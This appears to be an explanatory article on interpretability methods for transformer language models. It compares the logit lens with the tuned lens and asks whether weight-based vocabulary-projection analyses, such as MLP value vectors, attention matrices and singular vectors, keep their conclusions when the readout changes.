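# Does the tuned lens preserve the results of static interpretability analyses?

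## What is a static analysis, and why does it depend on a readout?

Static interpretability analyses examine a language model's parameters, or the internal values it computes on some text, to find out what the model has learned without interfering with the computation. Many of them end by translating a vector from inside the model into words, using the same matrix that the model uses to produce its output. This translation is called a readout. The simplest readout, the logit lens, applies the output matrix directly to the vector. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky et al., 2023) proposed a corrected readout, the tuned lens, which first passes the vector through a map learned for the layer it came from. By then, other researchers had already used the uncorrected readout to interpret weights, and some had edited models based on what they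 found. It therefore matters whether their results hold when the readout changes.

### The residual stream and the logit lens

The models in question are transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives, at each position, a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. In between it keeps one vector per position, the hidden state. Each layer contains an attention module, which moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each position separately. Neither replaces the hidden state. Each computes a vector and adds it to what is already there, so that for a whole layer

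h_{ℓ+1} = h_ℓ + F_ℓ(h_ℓ),

where h_ℓ is the hidden state that enters layer ℓ and F_ℓ(h_ℓ) is everything the layer adds. The final hidden state is therefore a running sum: the vector for the input token plus the output of every component along the way. Researchers call this sum the residual stream, a picture that Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) did much to spread. In the usual jargon a component "writes" to the stream when it adds a vector to it, and "reads" from it when it takes the dot product of the stream with one of its own weight vectors.

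After the last layer, the model normalises the hidden state and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. The product is a list of scores called logits. Each token's logit is the dot product of the normalised hidden state with that token's column. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

The logit lens comes from a 2020 blog post, *interpreting GPT*, whose author writes as nostalgebraist. The idea was to apply the model's last step to hidden states from the middle of the network:

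LogitLens(h_ℓ) = LayerNorm(h_ℓ) W_U.

LayerNorm, or layer normalisation, shifts the entries of a vector to mean zero, rescales them to a standard spread and applies a learned scaling. In the largest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, a hidden state has 1,600 entries and the lens turns it into 50,257 scores. Nostalgebraist found that the top-scoring tokens at intermediate layers were often sensible guesses. For example, after the text "We train GPT-3, an aut", one intermediate layer gave "oreceptor", while later layers gave "oregressive".

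Belrose and colleagues put the simplification in the logit lens in one line of algebra. The model's real output, written in terms of an intermediate state, is

LayerNorm(h_ℓ + Σ_{ℓ'≥ℓ} F_{ℓ'}(h_{ℓ'})) W_U,

and the logit lens sets the sum over the remaining layers to zero. It treats an unfinished total as a finished one.

### Three kinds of analysis

Vocabulary projection applies the same method to weights. An MLP writes to the stream by adding multiples of a fixed set of weight vectors, each with the same dimension as a hidden state. A researcher can multiply any of these vectors by W_U and read off the ten or thirty tokens with the highest scores. If they are all country names, the researcher would naturally conclude that the vector promotes country names whenever it is active. Dar, Geva and colleagues extended the procedure from these write directions to all the weights of a transformer,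 including the read directions, in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022). They leave out the normalisation because, they argue, it changes the size of an update but not its direction.

Direct logit attribution starts from a run of the model on a particular text. The final hidden state is a sum, and multiplication by W_U distributes over sums, so the logit of any token splits into one term per component: the dot product of that component's output with the token's column of W_U. If a logit of 9 for "Paris" broke down into 5 from one attention head, 3 from one MLP and 1 from everything else, the researcher would look at the head first. Normalisation is not linear, which complicates this, but Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that for a fixed input it is close to a linear map with a single rescaling factor, and a common factor does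 not change the proportions between the terms.

A probe is a small classifier trained on labeled hidden states to predict a property, such as whether a word is a noun. A linear probe computes g(Wh + b), where h is the hidden state, W and b are learned, and g converts the result into a prediction. High accuracy shows that the property can be recovered from the hidden state, but not that the model uses it, because, as Barez and colleagues stress, the residual stream can carry leftovers from earlier processing that later layers never use.

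Not everyone would call all three static. Dar and colleagues use the word for interpretation with no forward or backward pass, that is, without running the model or computing gradients. In this narrow sense only vocabulary projection qualifies. The narrow sense marks a practical difference: *Weight Oracles*, a 2026 paper on using language models to describe weights, argues that *Weight Oracles* (2026) and similar weight-reading methods need no inputs, whereas a method based on activations can find a hidden behaviour only if the researcher already knows which inputs to try. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), which deals with the image-and-text model CLIP, draws the same line and objects to the large datasets that activation methods require. In the broad sense an analysis is static if it only observes. Direct logit attribution and probing on stored activations then count as well, and experiments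 that change an activation to see what happens do not. (A textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Large Language Models*, has yet another usage, in which "static" describes classical techniques for relating inputs to outputs, and lenses of the kind described above are "dynamic".)

Belrose and colleagues' appendix on "static interpretability analysis" concerns parameters that write to the residual stream, so it uses the term in the narrow sense. Evidence about word lists drawn from weights does not automatically apply to attribution or probes, which depend on the readout in other ways.

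### The assumption behind a word list

Training fits W_U only to the hidden states of the last layer. Reading a layer-5 vector with W_U therefore requires assuming that a direction in the residual stream means the same thing at layer 5 as it does at the end. The architecture doesn't guarantee this. *interpreting GPT* already notes that a model could compute exactly what GPT-2 computes while also rotating the stream at each layer, and the logit lens would then produce nonsense.

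A nonsensical readout is less harmful than a plausible but wrong one, because a researcher would notice it. Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions, the vocabulary has four tokens, and there is no normalisation. A component at layer 5 writes the vector (1, 0), and later layers rotate the stream 90 degrees anticlockwise, so the vector reaches the unembedding as (0, 1).

| Token | Column of W_U | Score read at layer 5, from (1, 0) | Score on arrival, from (0, 1) |
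|---|---|---|---|
| France | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Italy | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| seven | (0, 1) | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| eight | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.6 | 0.8 |

Vocabulary projection at layer 5 gives "France, Italy", so the researcher records the component as one for countries. The component actually promotes "seven, eight". The wrong list is as coherent as the right one, so the researcher can't tell from its coherence that it is wrong. A learned map for layer 5 that reproduced the quarter turn would give the right list.

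The network can produce this rotation by addition alone. The later layers write (−1, 1), and (1, 0) plus (−1, 1) is (0, 1). Direct logit attribution would credit the layer-5 component with 1 for "France" and 0 for "seven", and the later layers with −1 and 1. These values are correct, but they would mislead anyone who took the component's direct contribution for its total effect, which is to raise "seven" and leave "France" unchanged. The rotation would not affect a probe at layer 5, since the probe learns its direction from layer-5 states and does not use W_U. Problems would arise only if a researcher applied that direction at another layer or translated it into words.

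Rotation between layers distorts the lists. Rotating the entire stream, along with the unembedding and every read and write direction, would leave all the dot products unchanged, and therefore the lists too. This is why the individual coordinates of the stream are arbitrary in theory. Anthropic's *privileged bases in the transformer residual stream* describes that prediction as false in practice and provisionally attributes the discrepancy to the Adam optimiser, a standard training algorithm.

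Nostalgebraist gives two reasons to expect that a real model is unlikely to turn its stream in this way. A layer that only adds to its input can very easily leave the input as it is, so the coordinates tend to persist unless there is some reason to switch. Training also usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over one big one. There is some experimental support too. Belrose and colleagues removed the 32 layers of Pythia 6.9B, an open research model, one at a time, and found that only the loss of the first layer did serious harm. If any other layer had made a quarter turn on its own, removing it should also have done serious harm.

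But this experiment cannot rule out a gradual rotation. If a vector turned 90 degrees over 30 layers, each layer would contribute 3 degrees. Removing one layer would leave the vector 3 degrees off course, with a cosine similarity of about 0.999 to its proper direction. This would barely affect the model, but a readout that skipped all 30 layers would be completely wrong. A direction can therefore mean nearly the same thing in neighbouring layers and something different in distant ones, and the logit lens relies on it keeping its meaning across distant layers.

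Belrose and colleagues report a gradual change of this general kind, which they call representational drift. In Pythia 12B, the covariance of the hidden states, a record of which directions vary and which vary together, grows less similar the more layers lie between two states, and it often changes sharply at the last layer. This is not conclusive evidence against the assumption, because covariance would also change if later layers only added new material to the stream and every existing direction kept its old meaning. The logit lens's failure on some models is stronger evidence. On a test passage in GPT-Neo-2.7B, it produced no interpretable predictions before layer 21. The assumption seems to hold well enough in GPT-2 for the lens to be useful, but noticeably less well elsewhere, so how far a word list can be trusted depends on the model and the layer it comes from.

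### What it would mean to preserve a result

Belrose and colleagues discuss methods that interpret weights and write that "we should expect the tuned lens to preserve their effectiveness". They test effectiveness by checking how coherent the word lists are and whether edits to the model guided by those lists succeed. Neither test compares the lists themselves, and "preserve" can mean at least four things.

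In the most literal sense, a static analysis's result is preserved if the same words appear under both readouts. For a given weight vector, we can measure this by counting how many of the top k tokens the two readouts share. In the two-dimensional example, the overlap at k = 2 is zero.

Preserving a result may instead mean that the same components rank highest. Many studies are meant to find which attention head or MLP contributes most to an answer, and the words are secondary. Suppose a new readout doubled every score at layer 5 and changed nothing at layer 20. Each vector would keep its word list, but a layer-5 component that used to score 3 would now score 6 and overtake a layer-20 component that scores 5.

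A third meaning concerns the share of vectors that are interpretable at all, which matters for claims such as "a fifth of a layer's weight vectors have a recognisable theme". This share can stay constant while every individual reading changes. If a vector's reading changed from "France, Italy" to "seven, eight", a measure of coherence would score it about the same, because both are equally good themes.

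The scientific conclusion, which a paper would state in its abstract, can hold even when the token lists change completely. If "France, Italy" became "Spain, Portugal", the lists would share no tokens, but the claim that a component promotes country names would still hold. The conclusion can also change when the lists contain the same tokens. Suppose a paper reports that the model settles on its answer at layer 12 because that is where one token first reaches the top of the list. If another readout moves this token from second place to first at layer 9, the top ten at that layer still contains the same ten tokens, but the finding shifts by three layers.

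A better readout should overturn a result that the old readout got wrong, so preservation in any of these senses is not always good. In the rotated stream, for example, a correction that left "France, Italy" in place would have failed. When the two lenses agree, the result does not depend on the choice between them, but it may still be wrong, since both lenses end with the same unembedding matrix and could share an error. Telling which reading is right when they disagree takes further evidence, usually an experiment on the model itself.

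## How does the tuned lens work, and in what sense is it more faithful?

The logit lens treats everything the remaining layers will add to a hidden state as zero. The tuned lens instead estimates this contribution from the hidden state itself. Belrose and colleagues develop the estimate in two steps, first introducing a constant and then a matrix.

### From zero to a learned map

Zero is a somewhat arbitrary value to choose. If the later layers add similar vectors whatever the text, their sum has an average well away from zero, and the model's final step has adapted to receiving that average. A hidden state from the middle of the network lacks it, so the logit lens feeds the final step an input unlike those it handled in training. The simplest repair is to add a learned constant vector b_ℓ for each layer:

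LogitLens(h_ℓ + b_ℓ).

If we ignore normalisation, adding b_ℓ changes each token's score by the dot product of b_ℓ with that token's column of W_U, which is the same for every text. This can correct a readout that favours certain tokens in every text, but it doesn't change how much a token's score differs between any two hidden states.

Changing what a direction means takes a matrix. Belrose and colleagues justify one by the drift in covariance between layers, and also by "rogue dimensions", a handful of directions with very high variance that are present at some layers and missing at others. Two of them appear at layer 4 of Pythia 12B and dominate the covariance from there on. Once the researchers remove them, the remaining drift is smooth. A learned matrix A_ℓ maps hidden states from the coordinates of layer ℓ to those that the final step expects, and the full formula is

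TunedLens_ℓ(h_ℓ) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ) = LayerNorm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ) W_U.

The pair (A_ℓ, b_ℓ) is the translator for layer ℓ. If A_ℓ is the identity matrix and b_ℓ is zero, the formula reduces to the logit lens. In the two-dimensional stream that later layers rotate by 90 degrees, the correct A_ℓ is that rotation and the correct b_ℓ is zero.

The translator estimates everything the later layers add as (A_ℓ − I)h_ℓ + b_ℓ, where I is the identity matrix. The real layers are not linear, and their attention modules also bring in information from other positions, which is not available to a map applied to one hidden state. The estimate will therefore be somewhat wrong on any real text, and the size of the error has to be measured.

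The tuned lens leaves the unembedding matrix unchanged. Researchers had earlier trained a new output matrix for each layer to read predictions out of image classifiers, but doing this for a language model takes a lot of compute. In the largest GPT-2, A_ℓ has about 2.6 million entries, whereas a new unembedding would have about 80 million. Belrose and colleagues found that a new unembedding also needed considerably more training steps and larger batches, and its final predictions were often worse.

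### Training the translator

The training target is the model's own final distribution over next tokens, not the token that actually came next in the text. At each position, training reduces the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

D_KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_v p(v) log [p(v)/q(v)],

where p is the model's final distribution, q is the lens's distribution and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the two agree and grows when q gives too little probability to tokens that p favours. This is a form of distillation, the practice of training one model to imitate another's outputs. Here a single affine map imitates the rest of the network.

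The choice of target matters because a probe trained on correct answers may learn to solve the task itself, and so find information that the model never uses. A translator trained to reproduce the model's distribution, including its mistakes, isn't rewarded for being more accurate than the model. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) uses both kinds of target on recent open models from the Qwen 3.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 4 families. Its test sequences follow a hidden Markov model, a random process whose true next-token probabilities are known, so one lens can be trained on the model's output and another on the true probabilities. The paper argues that the lens trained on the model's output can't learn anything beyond what the model has already computed. This is too strong if "already" means by the layer in question, because the target is what the model will have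 computed by its last layer, and a translator at layer 5 can learn to predict that from any information in layer 5.

Belrose and colleagues initialize every translator to the identity, which makes it equivalent to the logit lens, and train it for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, about 66 million tokens in all. They use stochastic gradient descent with Nesterov momentum, a learning rate that falls linearly from 1.0, and a weight decay of 10^-3. Training a full set of translators takes less than an hour on a machine with eight A40 GPUs. *What do your logits know?* (2026) uses the same procedure, including the hyperparameters, for models that answer questions about images.

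*LatentLens* (2026), a study of how language models represent image patches, writes the same map as h + Wh + b, with W starting at zero, so that A = I + W. In this form, weight decay shrinks W and so pulls A back towards the identity. A translator trained this way departs from the logit lens only where the training objective pushes it to, so some agreement between the two lenses is built in. When a result holds under both, part of the reason may be that training kept the tuned lens close to the logit lens.

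### How closely the readout matches the output

The logit lens fails visibly on some models. In more than half the layers of BLOOM 560M and OPT 125M, two open models from 2022, the lens's top token is often the input token rather than a plausible continuation. Belrose and colleagues also measured a less visible fault they call bias. They averaged the lens's probability for each token over a large body of text, did the same for the model's final output, and computed the KL divergence between the two averages. An unbiased lens would score zero. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens scored around 4 to 5 bits at most layers, even with the model's last layer included in the readout. For comparison, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, which differ about 75-fold in size, are only 0.0068 bits apart.

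A divergence of 4 bits means that the lens gives the tokens the model favours, on a geometric average, one sixteenth of the probability they should have, and 5 bits means one thirty-second. Belrose and colleagues object that such readouts can't represent a belief that the model updates from layer to layer, because an observer shouldn't be able to predict which way a rational agent's beliefs will move. Someone who knew which tokens the lens undervalues could bet on them at every layer and profit.

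The tuned lens has much lower bias, but low bias alone is a weak test. A readout that ignored the hidden state and returned the model's average distribution at every position would have no bias but would be useless. Perplexity is a more demanding test because it depends on the prediction at each position. It measures how uncertain a set of predictions is about the token that actually follows. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to choosing evenly among 20 tokens. The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens in all the model families that Belrose and colleagues tested, which include GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT, BLOOM, Pythia and GPT-NeoX-20B, and its perplexity varied less between independently trained models. Some advantage was to be expected, because the tuned lens is trained on an objective close to perplexity and the logit lens is not trained. The result is still informative because an affine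 map was enough to achieve it on text held out from training.

They then tested translators on layers they had not been trained on. The transfer penalty from layer ℓ to layer ℓ′ is the increase in prediction loss when the translator for ℓ is applied to states from ℓ′. In Pythia 12B, the penalties were low for neighbouring layers and grew as the layers' covariances became less alike (the Spearman rank correlation between penalty and covariance similarity was −0.78). This is consistent with the residual stream's coordinates changing gradually across layers. However, the penalties were higher when translators trained on layers with the rogue dimensions were applied to layers without them than the other way round.

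Translators trained on a base model also worked on a fine-tuned version of it. Vicuna 13B is a chat model fine-tuned from Meta's LLaMA 13B, and a lens trained only on LLaMA worked nearly as well on Vicuna as one trained on Vicuna. On general web text, the LLaMA lens's divergence from Vicuna's output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than the Vicuna lens's, and on conversations from Anthropic's "helpful and harmless" dataset there was no significant difference. Fine-tuning seems to have mostly preserved the directions that the lens uses.

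Later work on a much stronger model confirms the match with the output. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compared lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's 2025 model, and found that the tuned lens best predicted the model's next-token distribution at every depth. The tuned lens did less well on images. *LatentLens* applied the recipe to image tokens in four combinations of language model and image encoder, and the tuned lens beat the logit lens in only one, by 8.9% to 7.1% on the paper's interpretability measure, and did worse in the other three. Belrose and colleagues had thought it likely that their approach would work beyond text. One possible reason for the poor results is that the model's next-token prediction in the middle of an image means little, so a lens trained to reproduce it would gain little.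 *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), on when open models can explain closed ones, swapped in tuned lenses as an exploratory check with a single random seed and found no significant effect on its results.

### Do the lens and the model depend on the same directions?

A lens could match the model's output by relying on a direction in the hidden state that correlates with the right answer but that the later layers never use. Belrose and colleagues therefore tested faithfulness in a different way, by checking whether the lens and the model respond alike to changes in the hidden state.

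Their method for finding the directions that matter to the lens is causal basis extraction. It starts by defining the influence of a direction v on a function f, which can be the lens or the rest of the model, as

σ(v; f) = E_h [ D_KL( f(h) ‖ f(r(h, v)) ) ].

Here r(h, v) is the hidden state with its information along v erased, and E_h is the average over many hidden states. Influence is the average change in the output distribution when v no longer carries information. An optimiser searches for the unit vector with the greatest influence on the lens, then repeatedly searches for the most influential unit vector perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The search uses 131,072 tokens of text and takes a lot of computation because it can cover as many directions as the hidden state has dimensions.

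Belrose and colleagues erase a direction by replacing each hidden state's component along it with the average component over the dataset. Setting the component to zero would cause the same problem as the zero in the logit lens. Suppose every hidden state has a component of about 50 along v, with hardly any variation. The component doesn't help distinguish one text from another, but both the lens and the model may depend on its presence, and setting it to zero would make v look very important. Replacing it with its average would change almost nothing, so v would correctly get a low influence.

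They then erased each of these directions from the model's own hidden states at the same layer, ran the remaining layers and measured the change in the final output. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model had a Spearman correlation of 0.89. If the lens had relied on features that merely correlate with the ones the model uses, some directions would have been important to the lens but unimportant to the model, and none were.

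It is less certain that the lens uses everything that matters to the model. Even the directions with the least influence on the lens changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits, so the model is sensitive to some directions that barely affect the lens. Attention may explain part of this, because the researchers erased each direction at all positions at once and later layers can combine the damage, whereas the lens reads one position at a time. But the search also looked only for directions that matter to the lens, so it can show that what the lens uses is relevant to the model, but not the reverse. Belrose and colleagues report the correlation for the tuned lens alone, so it is unclear how much of the agreement comes from the translator and how much the logit lens would have achieved without it.

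The lens and the model can be sensitive to the same direction but change in opposite ways. If erasing v doubled the probability of "dog" in the lens and halved it in the model, v would count as influential in both. Belrose and colleagues test for this difference by measuring stimulus-response alignment. The stimulus is the change in the lens's distribution after an intervention on the hidden state, and the response is the change in the model's final distribution after the same intervention. They express each change as the log ratio of new to old probability for every token, then take the cosine similarity of the two changes. Tokens are weighted by the probability the model gave them before the intervention, so that thousands of rare tokens do not dominate the result. The similarity is 1 when the two changes point the same way and −1 when they are opposite.

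Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, "dog", "cat" and "horse", and an intervention changes the lens's probabilities from (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) and the model's from (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) to (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). The lens's distribution is quite different from the model's both before and after the intervention, but in both the probability of "dog" doubles, "cat" stays the same and "horse" falls. The alignment is about 0.92.

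The interventions in the real test used the ten most influential directions for each lens at each layer. Working in Pythia 160M, the researchers replaced a hidden state's components along these directions with those from another, randomly chosen text, one token position at a time. The new values were therefore ones the model produces naturally. Alignment rose towards the later layers and was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer. Because each lens had its own ten directions, the comparison does not separate the effect of having better directions from the effect of reading the same directions better. This test is still the more useful of the two for choosing between lenses, because it includes both lenses.

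### What a good match leaves open

A lens can match the model's output and respond to interventions as the model does, yet still mislead researchers about what a layer has computed. This can happen because the lens is trained at every layer to predict the model's final output. Suppose a model is computing the colour of an object, and layer 10 contains only the information that the answer will be a colour. The translator for layer 10 can reduce its loss by raising the probability of every colour word in proportion to how often each is the answer. If "red" is the most common answer, the readout at layer 10 will be "red", which will match the final output on many texts. A researcher would conclude that the model had computed the answer by layer 10, when it had not yet identified the object.

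Gurnee and colleagues observed this behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a question that the model answers by way of "Mars", the tuned lens ranked the answer, "red", first from 38% of the way through the network onwards, and "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks. They call the training objective correlational, meaning it rewards any feature that predicts the output, whether or not the feature helps cause it. Barez and colleagues accept the criticism in their survey, as does *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), a paper on finding backdoors in fine-tuned models.

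The same experiments help to explain why the tuned lens predicts so well in early layers. Over roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens's matrix has almost no effect. The directions that the tuned lens and the logit lens assign to the same token have a cosine similarity of around 0.9, and when Gurnee and colleagues removed the constant b, the two lenses' readouts became nearly identical. The tuned lens's advantage at these depths therefore comes from b, which applies the same adjustment to every input, towards the tokens that the model tends to produce. This improves the predictions on average but adds no information about the particular text.

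Gurnee and colleagues also report causal results less favourable to the tuned lens than those Belrose and colleagues reported in 2023. On questions that take several steps of reasoning, they removed from the hidden state the direction that each lens assigns to the intermediate concept. Removing the tuned lens's direction changed the output about half as much as removing the direction from their own method, the Jacobian lens, and the logit lens's direction did no better. This does not contradict the earlier finding, because Belrose and colleagues chose the directions with the greatest influence on the lens, whereas Gurnee and colleagues chose a concept in advance and used the direction each lens assigned to it. They also selected prompts on which the intermediate concept differs from the output, which puts a lens trained to predict the output at a disadvantage. But their test resembles reading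 a word list as a description of what a component contributes, which also relies on a single direction to represent a given concept.

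## How do weight-based analyses turn parameters into words?

Vocabulary projection takes any weight vector v, computes the token scores s = vW_U, and lists the k tokens with the highest scores. The tuned-lens version first applies the layer's translator to v. Published versions differ in which vectors they project and in how they decide whether a list is meaningful.

### MLP output vectors as stored values

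An MLP has two weight matrices. Each vector k_i in the first has a partner v_i in the second, and the output is

MLP(h) = Σ_i f(h·k_i) v_i,

where f is a function that sets negative inputs to zero or close to it. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading this as a memory. The key k_i detects a pattern in the text, and the value v_i holds what the model should predict when the pattern occurs. The coefficient f(h·k_i) changes from text to text, but as long as it is positive it doesn't change the order of the tokens in v_i's list. A single list can therefore describe v_i on every text that activates it.

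"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia, with 4,096 key-value pairs in each layer. For each pair, it compared the value's top token with the word that came next in the training text that most activated the key. One value in layer 15 had "each" as its top token, and 68% of the 50 texts that most activated its key continued with "each". The overall match rate was close to zero in layers 1 to 10 and rose to 3.5% in the upper layers, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess.

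Geva and colleagues acknowledge that they "naïvely" assume one embedding space for all layers, and suggest that the lower layers may use a different one. Annotators looked at 10 keys per layer and found at least one recognisable pattern in the texts that activated each key, even in the lower layers, where the patterns were often shallow, such as a shared last word. The test can't show whether the unembedding is the wrong readout for the lower layers' values or those values hold something other than a next word, such as information for later layers.

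Two years later, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, looked for themes instead of next words. Their argument for this starts from the softmax. If we ignore normalisation, adding m·v to a hidden state multiplies each token's probability by exp(m·s), where s is the token's score in v's list, and the probabilities are then rescaled to sum to one. With m = 1, a token that scores 2 becomes about 7.4 times as likely relative to a token that scores 0. At an intermediate layer, however, this describes the logit lens's distribution, not the model's output.

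They asked graduate students in language processing to read the top 30 tokens of 10 values per layer and mark any pattern that at least four tokens shared. They used the same Wikipedia model and the 12-layer GPT-2. One GPT-2 value had "drinks, coffee, tea, soda, burgers, bar, sushi" among its top tokens. In the Wikipedia model, 55.1% of the top tokens belonged to a pattern, compared with 22.7% for random vectors with the same mean and spread. In GPT-2 the figures were 37% and 16%. These are percentages of tokens, so they don't show how many values had a clear theme.

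The early layers did much better on this test, with at least 40% of the top tokens fitting a pattern in every layer of the Wikipedia model, including the layers where the 2020 test had found almost no matches. The results differ because the tests measure different things. A shared theme shows that a vector points towards a cluster of related tokens in the unembedding, whereas a matching next word connects the list to what the model does on a text. The comparison with random vectors shows that the lower layers' coordinates are somewhat related to those of the output, since an arbitrary rotation would have made the lists look random. But a smaller shift could still have turned one coherent theme into another.

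An intervention avoids this problem because it measures what the model writes. Geva and colleagues increased the weight of 10 value vectors in GPT-2 to steer it away from toxic language, and the toxicity of its text fell by almost 50%. This supports the readings of those vectors but leaves the tens of thousands of others untested.

### Extending the recipe to every weight

A write direction enters the stream that the unembedding eventually reads, so projecting it makes sense. A read direction k never enters the stream, only the dot product h·k. Dar and colleagues translate it by inserting the unembedding and its inverse between the two vectors:

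h·k = (hW_U)(W⁺k), where W_U W⁺ = I.

The first bracket is the hidden state expressed as token scores, so the second should show how much weight k gives to each token. The natural choice for W⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of W_U, which makes the equation exact. In practice, the analysis uses the transpose of W_U instead, so the equation no longer holds exactly.

They chose the transpose because people read only the top of the list. The equation holds when all 50,257 entries are present, but with the pseudo-inverse the largest entries represent the whole vector poorly. To measure this, they drew 300 random vectors, kept only the 1,000 largest entries of each projection, and checked how closely the products of the shortened lists matched the true dot products. The transpose scored 0.83 and the pseudo-inverse 0.10. The transpose also has a direct interpretation, since a token's score is the dot product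 of k with that token's embedding, and so measures how strongly k would respond to it. (GPT-2 uses the same embeddings for input and output.)

But in GPT-2 medium, the main model they studied, the pseudo-inverse did better than the transpose once the lists were long enough. In GPT-2 large it did better at most lengths, but so erratically that they still recommended the transpose. The word list for a read direction therefore already depended on the choice of readout before anyone proposed the tuned lens.

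Dar and colleagues analyze attention the same way. Each attention head has a query-key matrix, which determines how much one position attends to another, and a value-output matrix, which determines what the head writes when it attends. Multiplying either matrix by token embeddings on both sides gives a score for every pair of tokens. For a value-output matrix, the score shows how strongly attending to the first token promotes the second. GPT-2's vocabulary gives about 2.5 billion pairs per head, and Dar and colleagues list the top 50. In GPT-2 medium, one head in layer 19 pairs the start of a word with its end, as in "G" and "vernment", and one in layer 20 pairs "on" with "behalf" and "under" with "regime". They picked these heads by hand from 384, so the lists show that some heads are readable but not how many.

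They also ran 60 film reviews through the model to check whether the top tokens of a layer's most active weight vectors matched those of the hidden state the layer produced. The overlap was greater than with a randomly chosen hidden state. But this doesn't show that the words are right, because the same matrix produces both lists. If the stream at layer 5 had rotated, the weight vectors and the hidden state would have rotated together, and their lists would still overlap even though both were wrong.

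Another experiment fine-tuned the top three layers of the 12-layer GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative, then projected the changes in the weights onto the vocabulary. Many of the resulting word lists for the MLP keys and the attention query, key and value matrices contained words such as "amazing", "masterpiece" and "incompetence". The lists for the MLP values and the attention output matrix did not. This is surprising because these two write directly to the residual stream, so they have the clearest justification for vocabulary projection.

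The most ambitious test was model stitching, which connects part of one model to part of another. If the vocabulary provides common coordinates, a researcher should be able to convert a hidden state from model A to token scores with A's embedding matrix, then convert those scores to a hidden state for model B with the pseudo-inverse of B's embedding matrix. The exact inverse is the better choice here because there is no list of tokens to read. Dar and colleagues passed hidden states from the 24-layer GPT-2 medium to the three fine-tuned layers of the smaller model. Without training the connection, they report about 70% accuracy on IMDB, a collection of film reviews, in 30% of cases (3 of 11 random seeds). Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

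Stitching succeeded only from the top layers of GPT-2 medium. It is still better evidence for common coordinates than a readable list, because the receiving layers have to use the converted vector. In a similar comparison of BERT models that differed only in their random seeds, weights from a given layer of one model resembled those from the same layer of another only after projection. This suggests that independently trained models relate their layers to the vocabulary in similar ways, but it does not rule out drift, since the models could all drift in the same way.

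### Singular vectors

In 2022 two researchers argued that individual MLP vectors were the wrong units to project, because most of them produced lists of unrelated words. They projected the singular vectors of GPT-2's weight matrices instead. The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a matrix M as a sum of simple parts:

M = Σ_i σ_i u_i v_iᵀ.

The vectors u_i are mutually perpendicular unit vectors, as are the vectors v_i, and the singular values σ_i run from largest to smallest. When M is the value-output matrix of an attention head, each part takes the dot product of the incoming vector with u_i, multiplies it by σ_i and writes that amount of v_i. The decomposition therefore picks out the directions in which the head acts most strongly. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* then describes multiplying the singular vectors by the output embeddings and reading off the tokens.

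Many of the resulting lists have clear themes. In GPT-2 medium, one head in layer 22 had separate directions for writing, recordings, newspapers and social media, but the first singular vector often gave only very common words. The two researchers estimated that 70 to 80% of the top 50 singular vectors were highly interpretable in the later layers. Random matrices gave lists with no visible themes.

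To judge interpretability, they first labelled 40 directions by hand in the MLP input matrix of each of GPT-2 medium's 24 blocks, counting a direction as interpretable only if most of its tokens fitted one theme. Interpretability rose almost steadily with depth, and most directions were uninterpretable at about layer 5 and below. They then had GPT-3 label the first 30 directions of the MLP matrices in three sizes of GPT-2, and used a second prompt to check each label. GPT-3 rated more directions in the early blocks as interpretable than the hand labelling did, often 40 to 50%, and the share rose to 80 or 90% in later blocks.

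Labeling by hand and labeling with GPT-3 also gave different results for the smaller singular values. The researchers found directions harder to interpret as the singular values shrank, whereas the share that GPT-3 interpreted stayed roughly level. They warned that GPT-3 tended to label directions as meaningful too readily and that their own labels were debatable. The rise in interpretability with depth is more reliable than any single percentage because it appeared under both methods.

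One mathematical objection is that the directions may not be well defined. Suppose that two singular values of a head are both 10, and that v_1 scores 1 for "fire" and 0 for "dog", while v_2 scores 0 for "fire" and 1 for "dog". We can replace them with (v_1 + v_2)/√2 and (v_1 − v_2)/√2, and make the same change to u_1 and u_2, without changing the matrix. The first new vector scores about 0.71 for both words, and the second scores 0.71 for "fire" and −0.71 for "dog". When the singular values are equal, the matrix determines only the plane that the two vectors span. When they are nearly equal, it determines one pair, but a small change in the weights can rotate that pair by a large angle.

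The coherent lists are some evidence against severe mixing, because mixed directions should often combine unrelated themes. But if a head has one broad subject, mixtures of its directions may look coherent too. It could then be correct that the head deals with publishing, even if the split between newspapers and social media is an artifact of the decomposition.

*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) avoids this problem. It projects each token's unembedding vector onto the whole subspace that a head's weight matrix spans, then ranks the tokens by the length of the projection. Rotating the directions within the subspace doesn't change these lengths, so the ranking is stable. However, it gives one list for the whole matrix rather than one for each direction. The method also relies on the unembedding, so it doesn't correct for drift between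 layers.

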